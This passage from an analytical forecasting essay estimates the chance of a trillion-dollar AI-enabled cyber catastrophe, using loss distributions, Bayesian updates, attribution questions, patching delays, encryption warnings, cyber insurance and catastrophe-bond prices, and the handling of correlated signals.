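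These estimates have serious weaknesses here. They count stolen records, and a breach with ten times as many records rarely costs ten times as much. If cost rises with the 0.75 power of the number of records, an exponent of 0.7 for records becomes 0.93 for cost, and the chance drops from 20% to 12%. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) also found that a lognormal distribution described breach sizes well. A lognormal's tail thins faster than a power law's, so extrapolating a power law would exaggerate the chance of the largest losses.

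A physical or economic limit could also end the tail before $1 trillion. Such limits are hard to estimate. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that no breach at the time could exceed about 200 million records, but in 2017 Yahoo admitted that an earlier breach had affected 3 billion accounts. Halstead and Righetti's rough ceiling for worms is $150 billion. If that is right, no worm could reach $1 trillion, whatever the exponent. What a $100 billion event would show therefore depends on the kind of event. A worm that caused this much damage might be close to the worst possible, while a payment system failure could have been much worse if it had lasted longer.

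The loss table allows a direct but very rough estimate in dollars. With WannaCry's $1 billion as the lower cutoff, the standard estimator divides the number of larger losses by the sum of their natural logarithms, with losses measured in billions:

α = 6 / (ln 10 + ln 6.3 + ln 5.4 + ln 3.1 + ln 2.5 + ln 1.5) ≈ 0.72

This gives a 19% chance that a loss above $100 billion also exceeds $1 trillion. Only six losses exceed the cutoff, so the 95% interval for α is wide, from about 0.3 to 1.4, which corresponds to a chance between 4% and 54%. The table lists famous events and probably misses less famous ones nearer $1 billion. Adding five missing losses of $1.5 billion each would raise α to 1.07 and cut the chance to 9%.

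### How one event changes the yearly rate

A single event can also change a forecaster's estimate of how often such events happen. A common way to calculate this is to represent uncertainty about the yearly rate with a gamma distribution, which has a shape *k* and a number of years *T*₀. After *n* events in *T* further years, the expected rate is:

rate = (*k* + *n*) / (*T*₀ + *T*)

Someone with almost no prior information, represented by *k* = 0.5 and *T*₀ = 0, would estimate a rate of 0.5/10, or 0.05 a year, after ten years without an event. With one event in those ten years, the estimate would be 1.5/10, or 0.15, which is three times as high. Someone with a strong prior, represented by *k* = 2 and *T*₀ = 200, would estimate 2/210 (about 0.0095) after a decade without an event and 3/210 (about 0.0143) after a decade with one, an increase of 50%.

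The two people respond differently because the shape *k* acts like a number of events already counted. One new event triples a count of half an event but raises a count of two by only half. In general, the event multiplies the rate by 1 + 1/*k*. The second person's 200 years make their rate low but don't affect this factor, since *T*₀ is the same whether or not the event happens.

The starting estimate for a $1 trillion event was 0.1% a year, with a plausible range of 0.01% to 0.5%. A gamma distribution with a shape of about 1 has a similar spread, so observing one AI-enabled $100 billion event would roughly double the estimated rate of such events. If α stayed the same, $1 trillion events would be a fixed fraction of $100 billion events, so their estimated rate would double too.

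But adding a $100 billion loss to the table would also lower the estimated exponent, α, from 0.72 to 0.54. That would raise the chance that an event of at least $100 billion exceeds $1 trillion by about half, from 19% to 29%. Combined with the doubled rate, this would roughly triple the starting estimate, from 0.1% to 0.3% a year. The calculation can use the event twice because its occurrence and its size are separate pieces of information.

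Someone who suspects that AI has already greatly raised the risk could reasonably make a much larger update. Suppose a forecaster is 98% sure that the yearly probability of an AI-enabled $100 billion event is 0.1%, but gives a 2% chance that AI has raised it to 5%. The overall probability is about 0.2% a year. If the event happens in the first year, the two possibilities become about equally likely, and the probability for the next year rises to 2.6%, about 13 times what it was. A single smooth distribution with a shape of 1 gives little weight to the higher rate. Forecasters would therefore disagree about how far to update after a disaster largely because they already disagreed about AI.

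The absence of an event provides very little evidence. The calculation from the expert survey put the rate of AI-enabled cyber events above $100 billion at 0.13% a year. With a shape of 1, another ten years without one would lower that rate by only about 1% of its value, before accounting for anything else the forecaster learned in that time.

### How the accounting could decide the result

A forecaster needs to know what a reported loss includes before using it. The figure may combine stolen money (which passes from one owner to another), response costs (such as investigators, lawyers and repairs) and lost output (goods and services never produced). A $100 billion theft could ruin its victims without interrupting production, so it would be much weaker evidence of failed recovery than a $100 billion loss of output.

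*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* shows how much damage estimates depend on the method, even for ordinary cybercrime. The GovAI report reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Its own estimate of about $500 billion has three parts: about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, based on a US survey; another $200 billion in direct and response costs to businesses, based on a UK government survey; and about $100 billion in security spending. Both survey results were scaled up to the world. None of the three parts separately measures lost output.

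With a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, a single $100 billion event could equal a whole year of ordinary cybercrime or only a tenth of it. The event would be noticed either way, but investigators would still have to add up its parts. In this invented attack, the total depends on which parts they count:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money stolen | $15 billion |
| Response and repair | $20 billion |
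| Output lost by the direct victims | $40 billion |
| Output lost by their suppliers and customers | $35 billion |
| Extra security spending afterwards | $10 billion |

The full total is $120 billion, or $45 billion if we count only the kinds of cost that GovAI includes. If companies later make up half of the lost output, the full total falls to $82.5 billion. Whether the same attack reaches the $100 billion threshold therefore depends on the method. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) points out that company reports can overstate losses because revenue may shift rather than disappear, while estimates can understate the effects on supply chains.

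Real cases vary just as widely. Jaguar Land Rover reported £196 million in direct costs from the attack on it in the quarter when it happened, about a tenth of the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate. The data breach at the credit company Equifax cost $221.5 million in the short term, according to *Who Pays?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Legal settlements and court-ordered security improvements bring the total to about $1.8 billion or more, so Equifax belongs in the loss table only under the wider count.

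The first number in the news may also be badly wrong. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) lists 275 million exposed records for a breach of the education platform Canvas, but that figure was the attackers' unverified claim. Public filings had confirmed only about 18,400 people affected. A forecaster could avoid reacting to such claims by naming the body whose estimate will count and waiting, perhaps six months, for it to publish one.

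Judging such an event also requires a rule for which attacks count as part of it. If a hundred criminal groups used the same model and each caused $1 billion in damage, the total would be $100 billion, but no single attack would have spread on that scale. Counting the attacks as one event would overstate the evidence about shared systems. One workable rule is to count attacks together only if the same people directed them or one compromise made them all possible.

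### Whether AI made the difference

Even a perfect account of the damage wouldn't show that AI caused it. An attack that did $100 billion in damage would probably come from a well-resourced group that also had ways to attack without AI.

Estimating how much work each stage of the attack would have taken without AI can help narrow the question. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* makes similar estimates for 13 severe past attacks, including WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The estimates are based on what experts thought a typical security specialist at Google would need to repeat each attack without AI tools. The paper counts any stage that needed at least 10% of the total resources as a bottleneck. If AI had done only work outside the bottlenecks, it probably saved the attackers little effort. If it had done a stage that needed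 half the resources, the case for calling the attack AI-enabled would be much stronger.

Effort is an imperfect guide, however. An attacker who used AI for a stage that takes little effort might still have failed without it, for example if the opportunity lasted only an hour. Conversely, a state that used AI for the laborious stages might have been able to fund them without it. In the Binance case, the attackers are known to have used AI in one part of a five-month operation. To call the theft AI-enabled, investigators would have to show that the attackers had no other practical way to reach those two computers.

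The evidence will often support only a probability that an attack depended on AI. If investigators put that probability at 40%, a forecaster can count the attack as 0.4 of an AI-enabled event. With a shape of 1, the estimated rate of such events then rises by 40% instead of doubling.

A $100 billion cyber event should somewhat raise the estimated risk of an AI-enabled catastrophe, even if AI turns out to have made no difference to the event. The loss would still show that damage can spread that far and that victims could not restore their systems quickly. Spread and recovery are later stages of a catastrophe, and they work much the same way whoever the attacker is.

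### Whether a disaster would make the next one less likely

A large disaster could make a later one less likely by frightening governments and companies into improving their defences. This has some precedent, since better security made large hobbyist worms much rarer after 2005. A $100 billion loss would also make new rules on software security or access to AI models much easier to pass.

Past attacks also give reasons for doubt. NotPetya spread about six weeks after WannaCry using some of the same exploits, although Microsoft had released the patch before either attack. CSIS notes that SolarWinds avoided liability for the 2020 attack that spread through its software, so software companies did not learn from it that insecure products would be expensive. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that US agencies still need to improve coordination and leadership even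 for smaller attacks.

If the event triples a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe risk from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, defences must cut the risk by two-thirds to bring the estimate back to where it started. Defences would also take time to work. If the risk stayed at 0.3% a year for two years and then fell to 0.1% a year for three, the five-year risk would be about 0.9%, compared with 1.5% without a response and 0.5% before the event. The risk could be above 0.3% a year in the first months, because other attackers might copy a method that had just worked.

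The response also has to address what made the damage so large. After a $100 billion attack through one backup provider, customers might switch to a competitor with the same kind of access to all its customers' data. It would be more reassuring if companies reduced how many organizations a single stolen credential could reach and showed in exercises that they could rebuild their systems. Forecasters should raise the estimate when the event happens and lower it again only as they see such changes.

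### Learning from near misses

Waiting for a $100 billion event is a slow and painful way to learn. Precursor analysis uses smaller events, estimating how close each came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979. When equipment fails at a reactor, the commission's analysts calculate the chance that, given that failure, the remaining safety systems would also have failed and the core would have been damaged. They call the event a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million.

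The same method works for the route from a capable model to a catastrophe. Suppose an AI-enabled attack on one supplier gives intruders the ability to change data at hundreds of organizations, as the ConnectWise compromise appears to have done. A forecaster takes the intrusion as given and estimates the chance of each further step to catastrophe. To use invented values, there might be a 5% chance that such intruders want destruction, a 1% chance that the damage then spreads far beyond the supplier's customers, and a 10% chance that recovery fails. Multiplying these gives a 0.00005 chance of catastrophe per attack, or one in 20,000. Four such attacks a year would imply a catastrophe rate of about 0.02% a year by this route alone. If there were eight the following year, the implied rate would double, even if no attack had come close to costing $100 billion.

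Several 2026 events would be worth analysing this way. In October, intruders raised temperatures in supermarket refrigerators across France, ruining food at about 700 sites. French authorities blamed Iranian groups, and a second wave in November affected at least nine other European countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* reports that Iranian hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days in July, and that attackers hit more than 100 American water facilities the same month. In August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against critical infrastructure, but this does not establish that AI played a part in the UK shutdown.

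In some respects, these attacks came closer to a catastrophe than much more expensive ones. The Binance thieves took $6.3 billion, but they wanted money, and the exchange began restoring withdrawals within days. The supermarket attackers wanted to destroy something and reached hundreds of sites, though they did far less damage. But the refrigeration systems had similar controls, so the attackers could repeat much of the same work at each site. The blackout in GovAI's study would require different skills at different targets, all at the right time. A small attack that coordinated several methods against ten different kinds of target would be better evidence about the risk of such a blackout than another attack on 700 refrigerators.

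Precursor analysis is less reliable for cyberattacks than for reactors. Nuclear engineers know which safety systems a plant has and have records of how often they fail, while nobody has a comparable model of the world's shared software. The 5%, 1% and 10% estimates above could each be wrong by a factor of ten. Near misses can also lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk, because the same event shows that an attack got far and that something stopped it. The calculation accounts for both facts by treating the failed barriers as given without assuming that the others would hold again.

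It also shows which details investigators should publish. A count of breaches is of little use here because it gives a stolen customer list the same weight as access to a power plant. Stevenson reports that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 1,969 breaches in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than a year earlier, but that decline does not show whether dangerous near misses became rarer. For the ConnectWise compromise, whether the attackers could also have destroyed the backups matters more than how many tenants they signed in to.

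## Reading signals from defenders and insurers

The damage attackers do depends on both AI capabilities and how fast defenders work. If AI triples the number of attempted intrusions but better security cuts each attempt's chance of success to a quarter of what it was, successful intrusions fall by 25%. A forecaster who followed only capability tests would raise the risk estimate when it should fall. Four delays show how well defenders are keeping up: the time from a patch's release to a working exploit, from its release to its installation, from a break-in to its detection, and from an attack to recovery.

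### Patches against exploits

According to CSIS, the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Most of this fall is probably real, but the figures may overstate it. If they group flaws by year of disclosure, attackers have had eight years to exploit flaws from 2018 but only half a year to exploit those from 2026, so longer delays can't yet appear in the 2026 figure. That effect alone would reduce 2.3 years to about two months, which is still far longer than 1.5 days.

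Installation is much slower. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches estimated that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those under active attack. If half of the remaining systems install a patch every *h* days, the share still exposed after *t* days is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

With *h* at 55 days, 98% of systems are still exposed when an exploit arrives after 1.5 days. If attackers cut that time to an hour, the share would rise only to almost 100%, so faster exploits would add little to the danger. Faster installation would reduce it a great deal. If *h* fell to three days, 71% of systems would still be exposed at 1.5 days, but only 3% would be at 15 days, compared with 83% when *h* is 55 days. Installation time is therefore the better of the two delays to watch.

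Patching can't protect anyone from a zero-day until a patch exists. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Yearly totals had been fairly stable. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's counts as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Eleven per month would be 132 in a year, so 2026 was already unusual before August.

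If zero-days came to light independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. They are not fully independent, because one attack can use several together, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The count doesn't show how many attacks used AI, and it gives a flaw in an obscure product the same weight as one in Windows. It can also rise because investigators catch more attacks, or because attackers are using up their secret flaws before defenders' AI can find them. In the latter case, the count should fall again within a year or so, whereas a lasting rise would suggest that attackers have a new supply of flaws.

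### Detection and recovery

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported that intruders went undetected for a median of 11 days in 2024. That figure excludes intruders who haven't been found. It can also fall without any improvement in defence, because ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand payment. Even if detection took two days instead of 11, it would come too late against the fastest ARTEX attackers, who gained privileged access within hours.

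CyberCube (2026), a company that models cyber risk for insurers, argues that the ability to recover may now affect the cost of business interruption more than traditional preventive controls do. Recovery times vary widely. Binance began restoring withdrawals within days of a theft, while Jaguar Land Rover took about five weeks to begin restarting production in 2025. Two cases can't establish a trend, and a forecaster would learn more from regular, timed exercises in which many organizations rebuild their systems from backups.

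The latest evidence on containment is discouraging. CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* reports that clients of the insurance broker Marsh had 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, said organizations were taking longer to contain attacks and attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI. The ConnectWise compromise in mid-October may explain part of the rise, since a breach at one supplier can produce reports from many of its customers. The higher number of incidents could also explain the slower containment, because a response team with twice as many cases will take longer over each one, even if its tools have improved.

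### What Project Glasswing has achieved

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. About 50 critical-infrastructure organizations had access for the first two months, and the number then grew to about 200. CSIS cites Anthropic's report that large technology companies found zero-days five to ten times as fast with the model and uncovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of release.

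These are counts of discoveries, and CSIS doesn't report what share of the flaws vendors have fixed. A discovery protects users only after the vendor writes a patch and they install it. If vendors fixed 1,000 flaws a month, fixing 10,000 would take ten months, longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the frontier. Forecasters would learn more from the share fixed than from another large count of discoveries.

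They also need to know how many flaws remain. Suppose a product has 100 flaws that AI could find, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each. The attacker will almost certainly find at least one. The chance is still 99% after the vendor fixes 60 flaws, and it falls to 41% only after the vendor fixes 95. So the first few thousand fixes may do little good in software that is full of flaws, while the same effort could make a well-tested product much safer. If a newer model searches the same code and finds few flaws that Mythos missed, then few flaws that AI could find probably remain.

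A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a wave of fixes can make organizations that patch late easier to attack. The unattended attack system that Google found in November relied on patches for this information. CSIS expects the heaviest losses to fall on small and foreign firms, which are also the least likely to get access to the best models. Glasswing could therefore make large technology companies safer while ordinary break-ins elsewhere increase. That would probably still lower the risk of a trillion-dollar event, because damage on that scale has to spread through the software those large companies make.

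Anthropic's figures concern finding flaws, which is a different job from catching intruders. They provide no evidence that AI has shortened detection or recovery.

### Flaws in systems that everyone shares

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious breach this year. The expected number of breaches is ten, whether the risks are separate or all depend on one shared flaw. If the risks are separate, a year with more than 25 breaches almost never happens, but if they depend on one flaw, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 companies are breached at once. A trillion-dollar loss would probably require something like that shared flaw, so forecasters should track flaws in widely shared systems separately from the general rate of breaches.

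PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of a large share of the world's websites, is such a system. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days of the release of patches for two PHP flaws on 21 October 2026. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. The number of exploits is a poor measure of the danger, because if only three out of 300 worked, attackers could copy those three and ignore the rest. Their number does show that AI has made plausible attack code very easy to produce, and defenders lose time checking code that turns out to be useless.

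Two other numbers would be more informative about PHP. One is the share of websites still running a vulnerable version a week after the patch, and the other is how many of those sites attackers broke into. If many sites were still vulnerable but attackers broke into few of them, that would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean the flaws were harder to exploit than the large amount of code suggested.

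Encryption is even more widely shared, and much of it is harder to replace. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use. It called this, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said jointly that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography.

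The two statements are compatible. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who says they are "answering different questions". Spies can collect encrypted messages today and decrypt them once someone finds a method, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet may already threaten data that must stay secret for years. An organization is too late if

years of secrecy needed + years to replace the encryption > years until an attack works.

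If data must stay secret for ten years and the replacement takes five, an attack that becomes practical in 12 years would expose the data collected during the last three years of the replacement.

The NSA's warning is hard to interpret because the government has not disclosed what the companies found. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. But a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Forecasters would be mistaken to treat the two announcements as one event, or to count Anthropic's result as a break of today's encryption.

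The estimate of catastrophe depends heavily on which kind of cryptography is weak. Reading old messages would be a disaster for intelligence agencies but would not by itself stop factories or payments. Forging digital signatures would be more dangerous. Computers use these signatures to check that an update comes from its maker, so an attacker who could forge them could send destructive updates to millions of machines. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA told operators of military and intelligence systems to prioritize quantum-resistant signatures for firmware, the built-in software of a device, because they may be impossible to update after purchase.

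Progress on replacing encryption is uneven. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, reports that 73% of the human traffic reaching it already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. That protects web traffic from later decryption, but it doesn't show that software updates or old industrial equipment have switched. ITPro cites a report that only 27% of companies are on course to make the change in time. The December warning justifies at most a small increase in the estimate, while a practical attack demonstrated against a widely used signature method would justify a large one.

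### How insurers price an extreme loss

Insurers pay reinsurers to take on part of their risk, to limit their losses from any one attack on a shared system. Under a quota share contract, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of premiums and claims. Under an excess-of-loss contract, it pays only for losses above a threshold, which may apply to a single event or to a year's total losses.

A catastrophe bond passes the same risk to investors. They put in money at the start and receive interest, but the insurer keeps some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. The Geneva Association (2024), an insurance research body, found that most recent cyber bonds pay out when the loss from a single major event exceeds a threshold. Of all financial products, they therefore have the payout condition closest to the event being estimated here.

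A catastrophe bond's expected loss is the share of their money that a model predicts investors will lose in an average year, and its spread is the extra interest they receive for taking that risk. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded* reports that the insurer Beazley's 2024 bonds had an average expected loss of 1.15% and an average spread of 12.25%. For its bonds from the end of 2025, investors accepted a lower average spread, 8.83%, despite a higher average expected loss, 1.39%.

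The average ratio of spread to expected loss, called the multiple, fell from 10.71 to 6.84. Across all catastrophe bonds issued in late 2025, most of which cover natural disasters, the average multiple was 2.44. If cyber investors wanted only that multiple and didn't trust the model, a spread of 8.83% would mean that they expected to lose about 3.6% a year. The spread is the most they could expect to lose, since anyone who expected to lose more than 8.83% a year would do better with a safe government bond.

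These numbers don't directly measure the chance of a $1 trillion event, because a far smaller event could push Beazley's own losses over the threshold. They also vary too much to show changes in a small risk. Suppose the yearly risk of a $1 trillion event triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, and every such event wipes out the bond. The expected loss would rise from 1.39% to 1.59%, and if the spread stayed at the same multiple of expected loss, it would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. But the spread fell by 3.4 points between 2024 and the end of 2025 for other reasons, so ordinary market movements could easily hide such a change.

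### Prices before and after Mythos

Most published prices come from the annual renewals on 1 January 2026, three months before Anthropic revealed Mythos. The only later figures are for ordinary insurance and new bonds.

| Measure | Period | Result | Relative to Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber aggregate excess-of-loss reinsurance, risk-adjusted price | January 2026 | Down 32% | Before |
| Cyber stop-loss reinsurance price | January 2026 | Down 15–20% | Before |
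| Property-catastrophe reinsurance price | January 2026 | Down 12–15% | Before |
| New cyber catastrophe bonds | October–December 2025 | $450 million | Before |
| New publicly tracked cyber catastrophe bonds | January to 7 September 2026 | None | Mostly after |
| US cyber insurance prices | September–October 2026 | Still falling | After |

The 32% fall comes from an index by the broker Gallagher Re. The Royal Gazette's *Cyber cat price plunges after capacity oversupply* attributes it to an oversupply of reinsurance, in a market where prices had been falling since 2024. The index is unusual because it depends on the broker's own estimate of how risky the contracts are, as Insurance Business' *Historic softening in cyber reinsurance pricing as rates plunge 32%* explains. If the price stayed the same and the broker raised its estimate of the risk by 47%, the index would fall by 32%. A fall in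 the index can therefore mean that the broker thinks cyber has become more dangerous. Howden Re, another broker, attributes the 15–20% fall in stop-loss prices to a year without losses in part of the market.

Reinsurance prices for storms and earthquakes fell at the same time. Dyson (2026) reports falls of 12% to 15% on three brokers' indices and attributes them to surplus capacity. If the same surplus lowered cyber prices by 15%, factors specific to cyber lowered them by a further 20% or so, since 0.68 divided by 0.85 is 0.80.

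Mythos does not seem to have reversed the fall in cyber insurance prices. In September, *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported that US prices were still declining but might be near their floor. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reports that prices were still falling in October, even as Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold. Total spending on cyber insurance is nevertheless growing. The research firm GlobalData expects it to rise by 6.9% in 2026, to $16.6 billion. If prices fell by 5% over the year, that growth would mean customers had bought about 12.5% more cover.

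Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) reports that no new cyber bonds of the usual tradable kind had appeared in 2026 by 7 September, so investors in the main market had priced no new bonds since Mythos. Brittany Baker of CyberCube attributed this to conditions in the wider insurance market and said investors' appetite remained strong. Insurers have little reason to pay for a bond while ordinary reinsurance is cheap, so the absence of new bonds is weak evidence about risk in either direction.

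### Whether a calm market means low risk

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, and they see claims before the public does, so the fall in prices after Mythos is some reassurance about ordinary attacks, which insurers pay for every year. It is much weaker evidence that a trillion-dollar event is unlikely.

Cyber insurance would not cover many of the worst events. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies in its market to exclude war and state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of power grids, telecommunications networks or the internet. The week-long blackout that GovAI studied would probably fall under both kinds of exclusion if a state caused it, so an insurer could think such an attack likely and still charge nothing for it. National Law Review's *Cyber Solutions for Insurance Professionals*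 reports that insurers are rewriting policies to deal with AI and with attacks backed by foreign governments.

Payouts also have limits. A $1 trillion loss equals about 60 years of premiums at the 2026 level, so insurers could pay only a small part of it. Once a loss reaches a reinsurer's limit, the reinsurer pays the same amount whether the total is $100 billion or $1 trillion. The price of reinsurance therefore reflects the chance of reaching the limit but contains almost no information about losses beyond it.

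Most insurance and reinsurance contracts last a year. If the risk were 0.1% this year and 1% in five years, the correct price today would reflect only the 0.1%, and the insurer could raise the price later. Insurance Insider ILS's *Cyber* reports that Beazley's latest bond runs for three years, which makes its price more useful for judging future risk. But investors priced it in December 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic knew what Mythos could do.

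Competition can push prices down even when nobody thinks the risk has fallen. Musselwhite (2026) reports that in January, reinsurers wanted to sell more cyber cover than insurers needed. Similarly, Bloomberg's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* attributes lower returns on catastrophe bonds in general to a surge of new capital. A reinsurer that charged extra for a one-in-a-thousand-year event would lose customers to cheaper competitors in nearly every year, and those competitors might simply go bankrupt when the event came.

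Claims data are more useful than prices but can also mislead. Snape reports that loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, are rising. But if claims stay the same and prices fall by 10%, a loss ratio of 60% rises to 67%. To tell whether attacks are doing more damage, a forecaster needs the cost of claims per customer with the amount of cover held constant.

A calm insurance market should therefore lower the estimate only slightly. For example, if prices had a 70% chance of falling in autumn 2026 if a catastrophe were going to occur by the end of 2035, and an 80% chance otherwise, seeing them fall would lower an estimate of 0.9% to about 0.8%.

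### Price and contract changes worth watching

The renewals of 1 January 2027 will be the first since the Zero Energy result. Because new capital affects every kind of reinsurance, the most useful figure will be the change in cyber prices relative to property prices. If cyber prices rose by 20% while property prices fell by 5%, the relative increase would be 26%. That would be informative only if no large cyber claim had just come in, since insurers usually raise prices after losses to rebuild their funds. It would also help to know whether the models had changed, because a better model could raise prices without any new danger. In December, Beazley, Gallagher Re and the reinsurer Munich Re extended their joint model of extreme malware attacks to cover losses that spread through supply chains, according to Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von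 Cyberrisiken*.

Cyber bond prices would help show whether investors fear many attacks or one huge attack. Artemis' *Reinsurance linked investment* reports that the investment manager Man Group said in July that the high thresholds and single-event design of existing cyber bonds should protect investors from the turbulence that models like Mythos may cause. A thousand separate small breaches would not trigger such a bond. So if investors demanded a much higher spread on a new cyber bond, while the modelled loss and the spreads on storm bonds stayed the same, they would probably be worried about one very large event.

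Changes to what a contract covers may be more informative than changes to its price, because competition makes insurers reluctant to remove cover that their rivals still offer. If several large reinsurers cut the amount they would pay for any one widespread attack and cited their own claims data, a forecaster should raise the estimate. The change would add little if they cited only the Zero Energy test, which the forecaster would already have counted. New exclusions with no stated reason are harder to interpret, because lawyers often clarify wording after a dispute.

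The strongest reassurance from the cyber insurance market would be a multi-year policy that covers widespread and state-backed attacks at a steady price, has no infrastructure exclusion, and has a limit high enough to hurt the insurer financially if it has misjudged the risk. Few insurers now seem willing to write such a policy.

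## Combining the signals in one worked update

A forecaster who has chosen a likelihood ratio for each signal can combine them by multiplying only if the signals are conditionally independent. This means that, whether we assume the catastrophe is coming or assume it is not, seeing one signal would not change how likely the others are. Cyber signals rarely meet this condition. A better generation of models can solve a harder cyber range, lead to a stronger open-weight release a few months later and make automated attacks more common, so three alarming reports may all reflect the same advance.

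### Two signals with a shared cause

In the running example, agents passing a demanding test raised the estimate from 4% to 11%, because a pass had a ratio of 3. Suppose the release of an open-weight model with similar skills would also have a ratio of 3 by itself. If both happen, the new estimate depends on how much the release adds to the test:

| Ratio the release adds | Combined odds | Estimate |
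|---|---|---|
| 3 (independent of the test) | 9 to 24 | 27% |
| 1.5 (partial overlap) | 4.5 to 24 | 16% |
| 1 (nothing new) | 3 to 24 | 11% |

Correlation neglect is economists' term for treating related signals as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how this leads people to mistake agreement between sources for independent confirmation.

More signals of the same kind soon stop helping. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) notes that if the errors in a set of signals all share some minimum correlation, even infinitely many signals can teach only a limited amount. If the errors follow a bell curve and each pair has correlation *ρ*, then *n* signals are worth as much as

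*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.5, ten signals are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ten independent signals with a ratio of 3 would multiply the odds by about 59,000, but ten correlated ones that all agree would multiply them by only about 7.

### Judging the overlap

Forecasters can judge the overlap without estimating a correlation if they ask how surprising the release would be once they know that agents passed the test.

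Agents pass the test in 216 of the forecaster's 1,000 futures, 24 with a catastrophe and 192 without one. Suppose the release also happens in 18 of those 24 (75%) and 96 of those 192 (50%), so it adds a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The release then happens in 114 of the 216 futures in which agents pass, or 53%, up from the 21.6% chance the forecaster gave it before the test. If the signals had been independent given the outcome, a pass would have raised that chance only to about 24%, so the jump to 53% shows that they overlap.

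Surprise only sets an upper limit on the update. The release, which was 53% likely, could raise an estimate of 11% to at most 21%, and a surprising signal unrelated to catastrophe should not raise it at all. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) models people who treat two facts as unrelated because they don't think through what one would imply about the other. Asking about surprise makes the forecaster think through those implications.

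Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's will likely become available during 2027. A forecaster who reads "likely" as 75% can multiply their estimate by at most 1.33 when such a model is released. They should already have included most of the danger from wider access when they updated on the Astra models.

### An update for autumn 2026

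The starting estimate of 0.1% a year, or about 0.9% by the end of 2035, is based on sources from before July 2026, so it does not include later evidence. The ratios in the next table are judgements. Each one takes the rows above it as given, so that the same advance is not counted twice.

| Signal | Low ratio | High ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models solve Zero Energy | 1.1 | 3 | The ratio depends mainly on how far the reader expected it |
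| Agents attack weak targets almost unaided | 1.0 | 1.5 | Attackers have adopted agents, but these targets did not require the best models |
| Damage stays far below $100 billion | 0.9 | 1.0 | So large a loss was unlikely this autumn in any case |
| Defenders and insurers send mixed signals | 0.8 | 1.3 | Insurance is still getting cheaper, but attackers exploit more flaws |
| All four multiplied | 0.8 | 5.9 | |

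These ratios would move the 0.9% estimate to between 0.7% and 5.0%. The geometric mean of the two products is about 2.2, which gives a middle estimate of 1.9%. Someone who started at 4% would end between 3% and 20%, with a middle estimate of 8%.

The second row has a low ratio because attacks on neglected systems are hardly surprising once models can solve Zero Energy. It can still exceed 1 because the attacks show that real groups have adopted agents, which a range test can't. OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that one such tool, CAIRN, appeared in intrusions against American aerospace companies. July's breach of Hugging Face also belongs in this row, and the high value would be lower without it.

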